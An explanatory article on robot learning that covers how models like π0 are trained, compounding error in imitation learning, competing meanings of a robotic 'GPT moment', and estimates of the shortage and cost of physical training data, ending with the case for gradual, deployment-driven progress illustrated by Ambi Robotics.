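# Data scarcity in robot learning and the prospect of a sudden jump in robot capability

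## How robots learn, and what a sudden jump would mean

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which machines learn their movements from data instead of following instructions hand-written by engineers. The data may be recordings of people doing a task or the robot's own attempts at it. The field borrows many of its methods from chatbot research, and people who work or invest in it often ask whether robots will advance the way chatbots did. Within a few years, language programs with one narrow use gave way to systems that handle almost any request in text. One difference is that language models learned from text people had already written, while nobody has a comparable stock of recorded physical action.

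### One training example

To teach a two-armed robot to fold a shirt, a person can first steer its arms through the task by remote control, which roboticists call teleoperation. A computer records what the cameras see and where every joint is. How the recording is then used is easiest to follow in π0, a model from Physical Intelligence, a company that wants to build a model able to control any robot for any task.

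*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that receives two or three camera images, a command such as "fold the shirt", and the robot's current joint positions. For a stationary robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers, the positions are 14 numbers. The model outputs the next 50 movements, also 14 numbers each, which make up one second of motion at 50 movements a second. Software compares these 700 numbers with what the arms did in that second of the recording and computes an error. It then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of internal numbers that determine its output) in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats the process with another instant from the same recording or a different one.

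A minute of recording at that rate contains 3,000 such instants, though most are very similar to their neighbours. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that text works in much the same way, since trainers can cut one passage at many places and have the model predict what comes next each time. Unlike text, though, each new robot recording requires the use of a robot and a person's time.

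People fold shirts in more than one way, and a model trained only to minimise its distance from all the recordings would learn the average of a left-sleeve-first fold and a right-sleeve-first fold, which may not fold the shirt at all. Black and colleagues avoid this with flow matching, a technique that can represent several good answers at once. During training, software blends the recorded movements with random noise, and the model learns which direction leads from the blend back to the recording. When controlling the robot, the model starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the directions it predicts, ending at one set of movements.

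Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict the action an expert took in each recorded situation. The resulting controller is called a policy, a rule that takes an observation and outputs an action.

### Why copying alone falls short

Robot control runs in a closed loop: the robot observes, moves, observes the result and moves again. A mistake therefore changes what the robot sees next, whereas a program that mislabels one photograph has no effect on the next. If the gripper closes a centimetre to the left of the sleeve, the next images show a half-gripped sleeve. The person who made the training recordings may never have half-gripped one, so the policy may now face a situation its data do not cover. It is then more likely to err again, and a second error takes it further from the situations in its data.

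This is the problem of compounding error, which *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) dates to the first work on imitation learning, in 1988. The classic statement comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations the expert visited. If errors did not affect later steps, a task of T steps would bring Tε mistakes on average. But a mistake at any of the T steps can cause mistakes at every step after it, so the expected total can reach T²ε. With an error rate of one in ten thousand and a task of 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.01 to 1. This is the worst case, and a robot that tends to return to familiar situations will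 do better.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The learner attempts the task, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and those answers are added to the data for the next round of training. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to T if the expert could recover quickly from the learner's slips, but an expert has to stay available after the demonstrations end.

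More recent theory suggests that this problem is worse for robots than for language models. When a model chooses from a fixed list, such as words or chess moves, error grows at most polynomially with the length of the task, and under the error measure usually used for text, it may not grow with length at all. A robot's joint positions, however, vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in the continuous case error can grow exponentially with task length, even if disturbances to the physical system die away by themselves and the expert moves smoothly. The proof constructs two systems that cannot be distinguished from the demonstrations, so that a policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of them. In simulations of such a system, sending no commands at all did worse than the learned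 policies at first but better in the end.

Simchowitz and colleagues chose these systems to be hard, however, and their theorem covers only fairly simple policies, which choose each movement smoothly from the current state. Three common practices weaken the result: committing to a short run of movements before looking again (action chunking, as π0 does with its 50 movements), generating movements from noise, and recording sufficiently varied demonstrations. The theorem therefore doesn't predict exponential growth for a robot handling shirts, but it does give a reason for techniques that robot builders had already adopted. If the system is unstable to begin with, though, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid the exponential growth.

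Physical Intelligence describes the consequence for working robots in *π*0.6* (2025), its announcement of a later model. The company says demonstrations alone will readily get a robot to succeed about half the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

One way forward is reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises a task, receives a reward that depends on the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to good outcomes. The π\*0.6 paper (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cloned policy can at best match its demonstrations. By contrast, a policy that learns from results can in principle surpass its teachers. But it is hard to tell which action caused a success or failure. For example, a robot may fail to fit the filter holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at a bad angle much earlier.

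Amin and colleagues handle this with a second network, a value function, which estimates how many steps remain until the task is done. Suppose it estimates 300 steps before a grasp and 450 steps fifty steps later, after the grasp has gone in crooked. Fifty steps of useful work would have lowered the estimate to 250, so the crooked grasp has added 200 steps, and the training software labels those actions as bad. The policy trains on both good and bad actions with their labels, and in operation the software sets the label to "good". The robot also learned from corrections by a person who took over when it went wrong. In the company's own tests, the method and the corrections together more than doubled hourly completions on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate, though all the practice had to be done on a physical robot.

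### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the vision-language-action model

Most developers no longer train a network from scratch for each task. They start with pretraining, a long phase of training on varied data, followed by fine-tuning, a shorter phase on data for the specific task. A robot foundation model is a large network that has been pretrained on many physical tasks and that others can adapt to new tasks and robots.

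Black and colleagues pretrained π0 on public recordings and their own data from 68 tasks and seven robot set-ups. They then fine-tuned it on between five hours of data for the simplest tasks and 100 hours or more for the hardest. They argue for using both phases because of compounding error. Careful recordings of skilled folding contain few mistakes, and therefore few recoveries, so a model trained only on them is brittle. The messier pretraining data include recoveries, but a model trained only on those data folds clumsily. In tests on tasks such as folding laundry, building a cardboard box and packing eggs, the model trained in both phases earned more than half of the available points on every task. However, each task had only ten trials, and a half-finished job earned partial credit. Black and colleagues say that not all the tasks worked reliably, and that they could not predict how much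 data near-perfect performance would take.

Robot recordings are also a poor way to learn what a napkin is, or which of two objects counts as rubbish. The web is full of such knowledge, and vision-language-action models (VLAs) are a way to use it in robots. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Most recent VLAs, according to *DeMaVLA* (2026), a paper on folding clothes, start from a model already pretrained on images and text and add a component that produces the movements. In π0, the pretrained model has 3 billion weights and the added "action expert" has 300 million. Black and colleagues compared π0 with a version that lacked the web pretraining and found that π0 followed instructions much better. The other version was also about a seventh of the size, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from web knowledge, a problem they acknowledge.

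For decades engineers programmed each industrial robot for one task, and it could fail if a part arrived slightly out of place. According to the blog post *The Three Eras of Robot Learning*, laboratories ran "arm farms" between about 2015 and 2021. These were rooms full of robot arms that grasped and pushed objects all day, to show that physical data could train useful behaviour at all. Google's RT-1 then applied the transformer, the network design behind language models, to a large set of robot demonstrations. Its successor RT-2, in 2023, started from a vision-language model and treated movements as if they were words in a sentence, which made it one of the first VLAs. In the same year the Open X-Embodiment project pooled recordings from many laboratories and 22 different robots, so that one model could learn from robots with different bodies. π0, in October 2024, used data from that pool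 and replaced the word-like movements with continuous ones.

### Three meanings of a "GPT moment"

Because robot learning uses a method so similar to that of language models, people began to talk about a "GPT moment" or "ChatGPT moment" for robots. They use these phrases for at least three different events, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The oldest meaning concerns learning from a few examples. Before 2020, adapting a language model to a new task usually meant fine-tuning it on thousands of examples or more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, could perform many new tasks without any change to those weights. It needed only some examples in its input, typically 10 to 100, or sometimes just an instruction. This is called in-context learning, or zero-shot when the model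 gets only the instruction. The robotic counterpart would be a single pretrained model that could perform a task absent from its training data after seeing one or a few demonstrations, with no further training. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports something of this kind for short, simple tasks. Radical Ventures, which has invested in Generalist, uses "GPT-3 moment for robotics" in roughly this sense, but it also counts quick fine-tuning on a few examples, a looser standard than Brown and colleagues set.

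A sudden jump can also mean an abrupt rise in measured ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. For example, GPT-3 models scored near zero on a test of simple arithmetic across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion weights. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

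Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the main objection, which Schaeffer and colleagues raised in 2023, that the jump may come from the scoring method while the underlying ability improves smoothly. Suppose that folding a shirt takes ten moves, that all ten must succeed, and that failures are independent. A robot that gets each move right 80% of the time finishes 11% of its shirts. At 90% per move it finishes 35%, and at 99% it finishes 90%. The share of finished shirts rises much faster than the success rate per move. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because some of the jumps they found were on tasks that only required choosing a single answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) adds that on two large question sets,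 the turning point remained when the scoring gave credit for the probability assigned to the right answer.

The robotic counterpart would be a fixed set of physical tasks on which success stays near zero as data, model size or computation grows, and then climbs steeply. It would be much more convincing if a score with partial credit also turned sharply upward at the same scale. These curves plot success against scale rather than time, so a steep one means a sudden change in the world only if somebody increases the scale quickly. Not every announcement of a leap refers to such a curve. The "step-change in generalization" in Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) refers to performing tasks absent from the training data, which is closer to the GPT-3 meaning.

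Another kind of jump is rapid public uptake, which is what many people remember about ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of its release in November 2022, and that 10% of the US population was using it weekly in just under two years. Electricity took around four decades to reach 70% of American households. GPT-3 came out two and a half years before ChatGPT, so the new language ability arrived well before the public adopted it. The equivalent for robots would be millions of homes and workplaces using them regularly within a few years. That would also depend on factories, prices and repairs, which didn't hold back a service that people could open in a web browser. Chinese manufacturers shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly the world total, and universities and research institutes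 were still the main customers, according to The Next Web's *Unitree's founder says robots are nearing a 'ChatGPT moment'*.

### What counts as a general-purpose robot

The best-known definition of a robotic ChatGPT moment doesn't fit neatly into any of these meanings. It comes from Wang Xingxing, who founded and runs the Chinese robot maker Unitree. He wants a robot that can enter an unfamiliar place or home and handle about 80% of tasks from voice or text commands alone (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from ‘ChatGPT moment’*). An earlier version asked for 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar scenes, which, read literally, would allow a robot to fail completely in one home out of five. Wang's test sets a level of ability, so reaching it would count as the moment whether robots got there in a leap or by small steps over many years.

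Wang's test is still a useful start on defining a general-purpose robot. Such a robot can do most everyday manual tasks on request, including in places its training data never covered, reliably enough that nobody has to stand by, and fast enough that the work is worth handing over. It need not look like a person. Wang's test covers the range of tasks and the unfamiliar places, but it doesn't measure speed and is a weak test of reliability, since a robot that fails one request in five needs a good deal of supervision. Existing machines meet parts of the definition. A welding arm in a car factory is fast and dependable at one job in one spot. Unitree's humanoids can do backflips, but according to Wang they need retraining for every new task and work less efficiently than people.

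People hold four views on how such a robot might arrive. The first is that robots will improve gradually as companies use them for limited jobs and fix the failures they find. The second is that robots mainly lack physical data, and that enough of it will bring a jump like the one language models made. The third, held by some roboticists, is that the real limits are hands, touch and safety, which more training data would not fix on its own. The fourth is that general AI will advance robotics, because systems that are good enough at reasoning and research could solve its problems along with those of other fields.

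## Why physical training data are scarce and how large the shortfall is

Language models are trained on existing text, which is plentiful. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) scraped from the internet, and Potter cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. By contrast, a person who folds shirts for a living leaves no record of how their hands moved.

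### What physical work doesn't leave behind

Video is the closest thing to a ready-made stock of training data. The Berkeley roboticist Goldberg (2025) writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it. Many of the videos show people cooking, stacking cups or folding laundry. But behavioural cloning also needs the movements, and ordinary video supplies only the images. 一水 (2026) points out in *看了20万小时“人类干活实录”，机器人悟了* that a film of someone folding clothes doesn't show what angle a robot's arm should turn through or how hard its gripper should squeeze. Software can estimate hand positions from the images, but Goldberg considers the results too noisy to rely on. In manipulation, an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

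Recorded movements are also specific to the robot that made them. Joint angles from a six-jointed arm cannot drive a seven-jointed one until somebody converts them, whereas any program can read the same sentence. Liu Dong, who runs the Chinese company XYZ Embodied AI, said that when his firm trained on a raw mixture of more than 200,000 data points from over 20 brands of robot, the result was unusable. He said training worked only after the firm had put every camera angle and joint reading into one format. Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026) reports Liu's account and adds that even two production batches of the same robot can differ enough to cause problems.

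Most recordings leave out force and touch as well, partly because of the price of the sensors. Sacra's *Industrializing Data for Physical AI* puts a set of cameras at around $12, while a sensor that measures how hard a robot pushes and twists often costs thousands. A few datasets include these signals. Hao-Shu Fang, now at the University of Maryland, began one of them, RH20T, in 2021. It has more than 110,000 robot sequences of tasks such as plugging in USB cables and cutting vegetables, with force, sound and touch recorded alongside the images. Fang told Davison, in *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, that a model can learn from such data when contact happens and how it develops, which it cannot learn from vision alone.

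Nobody can speed up the recording, either. Goldberg observed in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of work yield only eight hours of data. Actual yields are lower, at roughly three hours of demonstrations per robot per day according to *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot*.

The hours also have to be varied. More than four million industrial robot arms were working in factories in 2023, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a blog post on collecting robot data at scale. Most of them repeat one job in one place, and Goldberg notes that their owners save little of the data. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, does save its data. Its parcel-sorting machines produced 22 years of robot data, or about 193,000 hours, in four calendar years while handling over 100 million packages. That is nearly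 twenty times as many hours as Physical Intelligence collected for π0. The data helped Ambi move from sorting parcels to stacking them, but they include no examples of robots handling shirts.

### How people collect the data, and what it costs

Teleoperation produces the data that best match the robot, because they are recorded on the machine that will use them. However, Potter notes that operators usually can't feel what the robot touches and that, as he understands it, only a fraction of what they record is useful. Generalist says the missing force feedback, the delay and the poor view also make operators slower and less fluid than they would be with their own hands. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper from the Chinese electronics company's robotics team, reports that teleoperators tend to record the same few tasks in the same few places. The DROID project addressed this lack of variety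 by having 50 collectors across three continents record in realistic settings such as graduate students' homes. One collector spent much of the project driving robots around in rented vans.

China has built an industry around this work. By the end of June 2026 it had more than 70 robot training grounds in operation and 46 planned or under construction, according to incomplete statistics reported in the state-owned Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*). One of them, run by the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, has over 30 mock scenes from homes, shops, factories and medical settings on nearly 6,000 square metres. It has delivered almost 30,000 hours of data to outside clients and aims to build a dataset of one million hours, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*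 (2026). At three hours per robot per day, its 150 or so robots would need about six years to record that much, though the centre also has more than 100 recording devices that need no robot.

The best-known device of this sort is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), from a team at Stanford and Columbia. A person does the task while holding a two-fingered gripper with a camera at the wrist. The gripper has the same geometry as the robot's, so its recorded path transfers to the robot far more directly than a bare hand's would. Xiaomi's team used such grippers, together with head-mounted or other first-person cameras, to gather over 100,000 hours of data in homes, offices, industrial sites and outdoors. It collected about 7,200 hours from its own robots. It then had a vision-language model describe each clip, which took roughly two weeks for the whole collection.

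Other companies pay people to film themselves. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, did this through a phone app for four months before announcing it. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports 16 million uploaded videos and $15 million paid to contributors, a little under a dollar a video. Memories.ai, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, recruits gig workers with cameras and says its customers include three leading AI laboratories (Shao 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). The chipmaker NVIDIA adds head and hand tracking to its first-person video so that software can convert the hand's path into a path for a robot arm. But video of human hands contains no information about a particular robot's joint torques, sense of touch or motor limits, as O'Shei (2026) points out in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*.

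Filming costs about 100 yuan per hour of footage, and preparing that hour for training costs 500 to 700 yuan, according to an unnamed industry expert cited in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). The same article warns that data made to one customer's specification can be hard to resell. The available figure for robots is a guess from *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, which suggests that running 1,000 robots for a year to collect varied data would be a billion-dollar project. That works out to $114 per robot-hour if the robots never stop, and about three times as much if they work eight hours a day.

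### Where the 100,000 years come from

The most quoted estimate of the shortfall comes from Goldberg's August 2025 essay in *Science Robotics*. He estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a contemporary vision-language model, using a conversion he credits to a 2024 social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. The largest reported teleoperation dataset held about one year of data, which many people and robots working in parallel had collected in a little under a year. At that pace, collecting a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's would also take about 100,000 years. Goldberg uses the comparison to argue for putting conventionally engineered robots to commercial use and collecting data as they work, which is also Ambi's business. He doesn't intend it as a forecast.

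The essay doesn't show the arithmetic, but it is easy to check. Potter puts the training sets of the biggest language models at tens of trillions of tokens. Take 15 trillion, and a reader who gets through 250 words a minute, or about 330 tokens:

15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 330 ≈ 45 billion minutes ≈ 86,000 years

This calculation assumes that the reader never sleeps. The result is close to Goldberg's figure if that figure covers only text, as he said in his interview with The Robot Report, but the essay counts images too.

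Other people have done the same calculation with different inputs. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes a faster reader and "trillions of tokens", and gets 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years of nonstop reading. Yao Maoqing, a senior vice president at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, starts from 100 trillion tokens spoken aloud and gets 10 billion hours, or over a million years. These two estimates differ by a factor of 100. All of these calculations convert the amount of text used to train a language model into hours at an assumed reading or speaking speed, and none uses data about robots.

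The estimated shortfall depends most on which language model is used for comparison. At 330 tokens a minute, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens come to about 15 million hours, or 1,700 years. GPT-3's training text is arguably the right comparison for estimating when robots might reach a "GPT-3 moment", and it gives a target nearly sixty times smaller than Goldberg's.

### Why an hour of reading is not an hour of robot data

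Even a well-chosen target in reading hours is a poor guide to how much data a robot needs. An hour of reading at the pace above is about 20,000 tokens, while an hour of π0's recordings contains about 2.5 million joint positions, excluding images. The robot data are far larger by volume but more repetitive, since a sleeve looks almost the same a fiftieth of a second later, while the next word in a sentence usually adds information.

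*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* tries to correct for this repetition by counting each camera frame as one useful token, at ten frames a second. At that rate, a single robot recording non-stop would need about 6,300 years to match the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2, an earlier language model from Meta. The post multiplies this by ten to allow for idle time and wasted recordings, then rounds up to 70,000 robot-years. With 1,000 robots, collection would take 70 years, which the post cuts to under a year by assuming that simulation and human video can each replace most of the robot data. The author calls the calculation "made-up math", which is fair because nobody has measured how many tokens a frame is worth. If it were ten instead of one, all these time estimates would be a tenth as long.

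Goldberg thinks robots need more data than the reading comparison implies. He told 80,000 Hours that sentences are strings drawn from about 20,000 commonly used words, while the possible motions in space are incomparably more numerous. But the amount of data robots need need not grow in proportion to the number of possible motions. Possible sentences also vastly outnumber those that any language model has been trained on, and the models still work because sentences share structure. Movements share structure too, since lifting a mug is much like lifting a jar. Web pretraining also gives a VLA part of the necessary knowledge.

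Direct estimates of how much data is needed also disagree. Zhang cites an estimate by the brokerage GF Securities of at least 10 million hours for models fit for practical use. Yao estimates 100 million hours for a success rate of 70% to 80% on common tasks, but he runs Maniformer, an AgiBot subsidiary that collects such data, so he has an interest in a large number. Tan Ping, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told a conference in November 2026 that it could take a billion hours, according to Caixin's *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈 行业探索多样化采集* (2026). Tan extrapolated from how efficiently language models learn, so his estimate again raises the problem of comparing text with movement.

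### How much data exists

Announcements often don't distinguish between recordings from robots and recordings from people. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described 270,000 hours of "real-world manipulation trajectories" from thousands of "data collection devices and robots". Five months later, the company said it had trained the base models of both GEN-0 and its successor, GEN-1, on recordings from cheap devices worn by people, without any robot data. The largest collections all come from people. One is Build AI's video dataset Egocentric-1M, which grew from 10,000 hours to a million in five months, according to Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026* (2026). Another is the smaller dataset behind NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026), in which every hour is labeled with hand movements.

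The table converts hours into years of recording day and night. Most of the figures are the collectors' own.

| Date | Dataset or model | Hours | Years | What it records | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot data** | | | | | |
| 2023 | Open X-Embodiment | about 2,000 | 0.2 | 22 types of robot, mostly in laboratories | Davison |
| 2024 | π0 | about 10,000 | 1.1 | Physical Intelligence's robots | *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* |
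| 2025 | Ambi Robotics | about 193,000 | 22 | parcel-handling robots at work | Goldberg |
| July 2026 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, robot part | over 7,200 | 0.8 | mobile and two-armed robots | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
| **Human data** | | | | | |
| Nov 2025 | GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 | people with wearable devices | Generalist |
| Feb 2026 | EgoScale | over 20,854 | 2.4 | first-person video with labelled movements | *EgoScale* |
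| April 2026 | GEN-1 | over 500,000 | 57 | people with wearable devices | Generalist |
| April 2026 | Egocentric-1M | about 1,000,000 | 114 | first-person video | Labellerr |
| July 2026 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, human part | over 100,000 | 11 | people with handheld grippers | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
| Sept 2026 | Maniformer | over 1,000,000 | 114 | recordings made without robots | Yicai Global |
| Nov 2026 | NVIDIA Human-1M | 1,000,000, of which 100,000 public | 114 | first-person video with head and hand tracking | O’Shei |

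Before Open X-Embodiment, the largest robot datasets in research use held a few tens of hours. DROID became one of the major components of Open X-Embodiment. Robot data have grown a great deal since then. The data company Scale AI told Davison that it had collected more than 100,000 hours in a single year with teleoperators and self-operating robots. But human data have grown faster. Dyna Robotics says it has trained on over a million hours of human video and is aiming for 10 million.

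Estimates also differ in which hours they count. Zhang quotes an industry estimate that China has only about 500,000 hours of "compliant" physical interaction data, but Maniformer alone claimed over a million hours that same month. Both figures can be right only if the estimate's definition excludes much of Maniformer's data.

### How long catching up would take

Goldberg's 100,000 years are about 877 million hours. Generalist said in November 2025 that it was adding over 10,000 hours a week. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting 877 million would take about 1,700 years. But that total is only about 1,750 times GEN-1's 500,000 hours, so eleven doublings of GEN-1's stock would exceed it. If the stock keeps doubling, the wait depends almost entirely on how long each doubling takes.

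| Assumption | Time to 877 million hours |
|---|---|
| 10,000 new hours a week, never rising | about 1,700 years |
| 43,200 new hours a day, never rising | about 56 years |
| 500,000 hours, doubling every two years | about 22 years |
| 500,000 hours, doubling every year | about 11 years |
| 500,000 hours, doubling every six months | about 5 years |

Figure's video uploads total 43,200 hours a day, or 30 minutes of footage every second. That total includes poor, fraudulent and duplicate clips that Figure later filters out, and the company doesn't publish how much remains. Figure says it is on a path to a hundred times that rate, at which it would collect 877 million hours of raw video in about seven months.

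Past growth doesn't settle which row to believe. Generalist's collection went from 270,000 hours to just over 500,000 in five months. If that growth is exponential, the collection doubles every five or six months and the gap closes in about five years. But a steady 10,600 hours a week would produce the same increase, and closing the gap would then take about 1,600 years. Build AI's growth is a reason to doubt the exponential projection. If its video collection had kept multiplying as it did up to April 2026, it would have passed 877 million hours by mid-November. In late November, Tan said that only a few companies claimed even a million hours.

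Doubling also gets harder as the stock grows. If the stock doubled every year, the final year would require 438 million new hours, or about 220,000 people each recording 2,000 hours. At the Chinese expert's prices for filming and preparation, the full 877 million hours would cost roughly 530 to 700 billion yuan. That is a huge sum for one company but not an impossible one for a large industry, and it would pay for human video rather than robot data. The smaller target, based on GPT-3, is 15 million hours. Reaching it from 500,000 hours would take five doublings, or 28 years at a constant 10,000 hours a week.

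### Complaints about quality in China

Several Chinese robot makers that buy data told Yicai Global in September 2026 that the quality from collection companies was inconsistent, which none of the sums above take into account. The head of one of these robot makers, Unbounded Dynamics, said that collection centres lack the atmosphere and complexity of real factories and shops. Liu Lige, who is in charge of warehouse robots at JD Logistics, told Gasgoo that parcels in laboratory recordings mostly have standard shapes, while a real warehouse has reflective packaging, floppy bags and tangled tape.

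The Beijing centre reports that over 95% of its data pass its quality requirements, but this doesn't show how varied the data are, since a recording of a tidy parcel can also pass. Figure counts 116 environments in every 1,000 hours of its video, whereas the Beijing centre has about 30 scenes in total. The two may define a setting differently, but real homes and workplaces clearly provide variety that the centre's staff have to create in mock rooms.

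Some problems arise after the data are recorded. Wu Wei, chief executive of Manifold AI, said robotics firms concentrate on acquiring data and neglect cleaning, labelling and checking them, whereas self-driving car companies label data, check them and label them again. Tan told the November conference that nobody yet knows how to balance quantity against quality, but that scale without quality will not produce a reliable model.

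Generalist has published one of the few measurements of how the source of training data affects robot models. It trained models on eight datasets from different suppliers and collection methods, then compared the models' errors in predicting movements on ten sets of long tasks. The published errors differ by less than 5% between the best and worst datasets, which suggests that the source of the data makes some difference. Generalist concludes that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but the comparison doesn't support this, because the differences are small and the company doesn't give the datasets' sizes.

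Several of the Chinese developers want to collect data from robots doing real jobs instead. Xi Yue, co-founder of the robot maker Robotera, says customers won't allow this until the robots are fairly capable. Xi's rule of thumb is to reach 70 out of 100 before deployment, then use workplace data to reach 90 or more. Robotera's parcel-handling robots started out inaccurate and took several months to improve. Xi expects better data to cut that to a few weeks for later robots in similar workplaces.

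## The view that robots will improve gradually through deployment and engineering

Xi's plan to learn from robots at work resembles Goldberg's proposal for robotics as a whole. Goldberg thinks collection alone won't close a data gap of 100,000 years. He considers teleoperation too slow, and simulation and online video too inaccurate for teaching robots to handle objects. That leaves data from robots doing useful work. But developers need varied data to build general-purpose robots, and the robots that would record it are general-purpose robots, which don't exist yet.

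### Starting with narrow jobs

In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), Goldberg proposes starting with jobs in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings hardly change, such as sorting parcels. A company can build a robot good enough to sell for such a job long before anyone can build one that works in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot records data while it works, and the company uses the data to improve it. Some of what the robot learns also carries over to similar jobs, where the next robots record slightly different data. Goldberg calls this a "data flywheel" and expects it to continue until there are enough data for a general-purpose robot. He therefore expects steady progress from one application to the next, with no sudden leap.

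The first robots become good enough to sell through what Goldberg calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning methods based on geometry and physics. Once a camera has located a parcel, inverse kinematics, a geometric calculation, gives the joint angles that put the gripper on it, and a motion planner finds a path that avoids obstacles. Neither step needs training data. Engineers can test each one separately, often guarantee that it works, and replace it when something better comes along. Faults are much harder to trace in a single network that turns camera images directly into movements. Goldberg still wants robots to use learning. He credits Ambi's success to a mixture of learned models and engineering, and has heard that the driverless-taxi company Waymo also combines the two.

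A working fleet could quickly produce the volume of data needed. Ten thousand robots running day and night would record 100,000 years of data in ten years. The four million industrial arms already in factories could record that much in about nine days, but their work is repetitive, so Goldberg's plan depends on fleets taking on more varied jobs as they grow.

Goldberg also makes a financial argument. He told 80,000 Hours that inflated expectations could end in a "winter", in which disappointed investors stop funding the field for years. A robot that earns money from customers is less exposed to that. Google's parent company, Alphabet, closed its Everyday Robots project in 2023 after seven years. The project's former chief executive, Hans Peter Brondmo, has written that building such complex systems takes more patience than venture-funded start-ups have historically had, according to Axios'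 *The slow road to smart robots* (2024).

Companies with more ambitious products also want to deploy early. Agility Robotics hopes to put its humanoids in homes one day, but it has started with moving warehouse bins and loading and unloading pallets, as it explains in *The Realistic Pathway to Home*. Skild is trying to build one general model for any robot, and its co-founder Deepak Pathak argues that the first company to deploy will win because its robots will generate the data, Fortune (2026) reports. Pathak and Goldberg agree on the flywheel, but Goldberg relies on conventional engineering to start it.

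### What parcel sorting has taught Ambi's robots

Goldberg's main example is Ambi Robotics. He co-founded the company and is its chief scientist, so he has a financial interest in the argument. Ambi's sorting machines pick up parcels with suction cups and put them into mail sacks. The company first trained them in simulation to grasp, then deployed more than 80. By January 2025 the machines had recorded over 200,000 hours of work.

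The machines handled 100 million parcels in roughly that time, or about 500 an hour. Goldberg writes that they drop a parcel a few times an hour and that people help when this happens. If "a few" means three, the robots fail about once in 170 parcels. A warehouse can tolerate that because somebody is nearby and a dropped parcel usually does little harm.

The recordings are more specialised than one might expect from the total. Satish, Mahler and Goldberg, in *PRIME-1*, describe well over a billion images of parcels being picked up and put down. Their model, PRIME-1, learned from 20 million of these, in pairs showing the same scene from two cameras. During pretraining, it reconstructed image data from one viewpoint using the other, a way of learning depth and shape without data on robot movements. Ambi then fine-tuned the model to judge distances and predict whether a grasp would succeed.

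The fine-tuned model's distance errors were 19% lower than those of the best model Ambi had been using, and its errors in predicting grasp success were 16% lower. Distance errors kept falling as the amount of pretraining data grew, with no clear sign of levelling off, and Ambi had used only about a tenth of its data. These are good results for a company that sorts parcels, but Satish and colleagues measured them on stored images, so they don't show how many fewer parcels the robots drop.

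Stacking is a better test of whether the data help with other tasks. In 2025 Ambi introduced AmbiStack, a machine that packs boxes onto pallets, where a badly placed box wastes space or may bring down the pile. Its vision system drew on the sorting data, which helped it see and pick up boxes. But the machine learned where to put each box through reinforcement learning in simulation, which Ambi Robotics (2025) advertised as a way to avoid "tedious real world data collection". A third product, AmbiVision, reads labels and identifies items, which are also perception tasks. Ambi's chief technology officer, Jeff Mahler, told Vision Systems Design for *Next‑Gen Vision and OCR for Supply Chain Operations* that its model learned from simulated data and from more than 250,000 hours of fleet operation.

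Ambi's reliance on simulation seems to conflict with Goldberg's view that simulation is unreliable for manipulation. This is probably because lifting boxes with suction cups is a fairly easy case. Lifting a rigid box involves far fewer changing contacts than folding a shirt, and the robot has no fingers to coordinate. That limits what we can infer from Ambi's experience about harder tasks.

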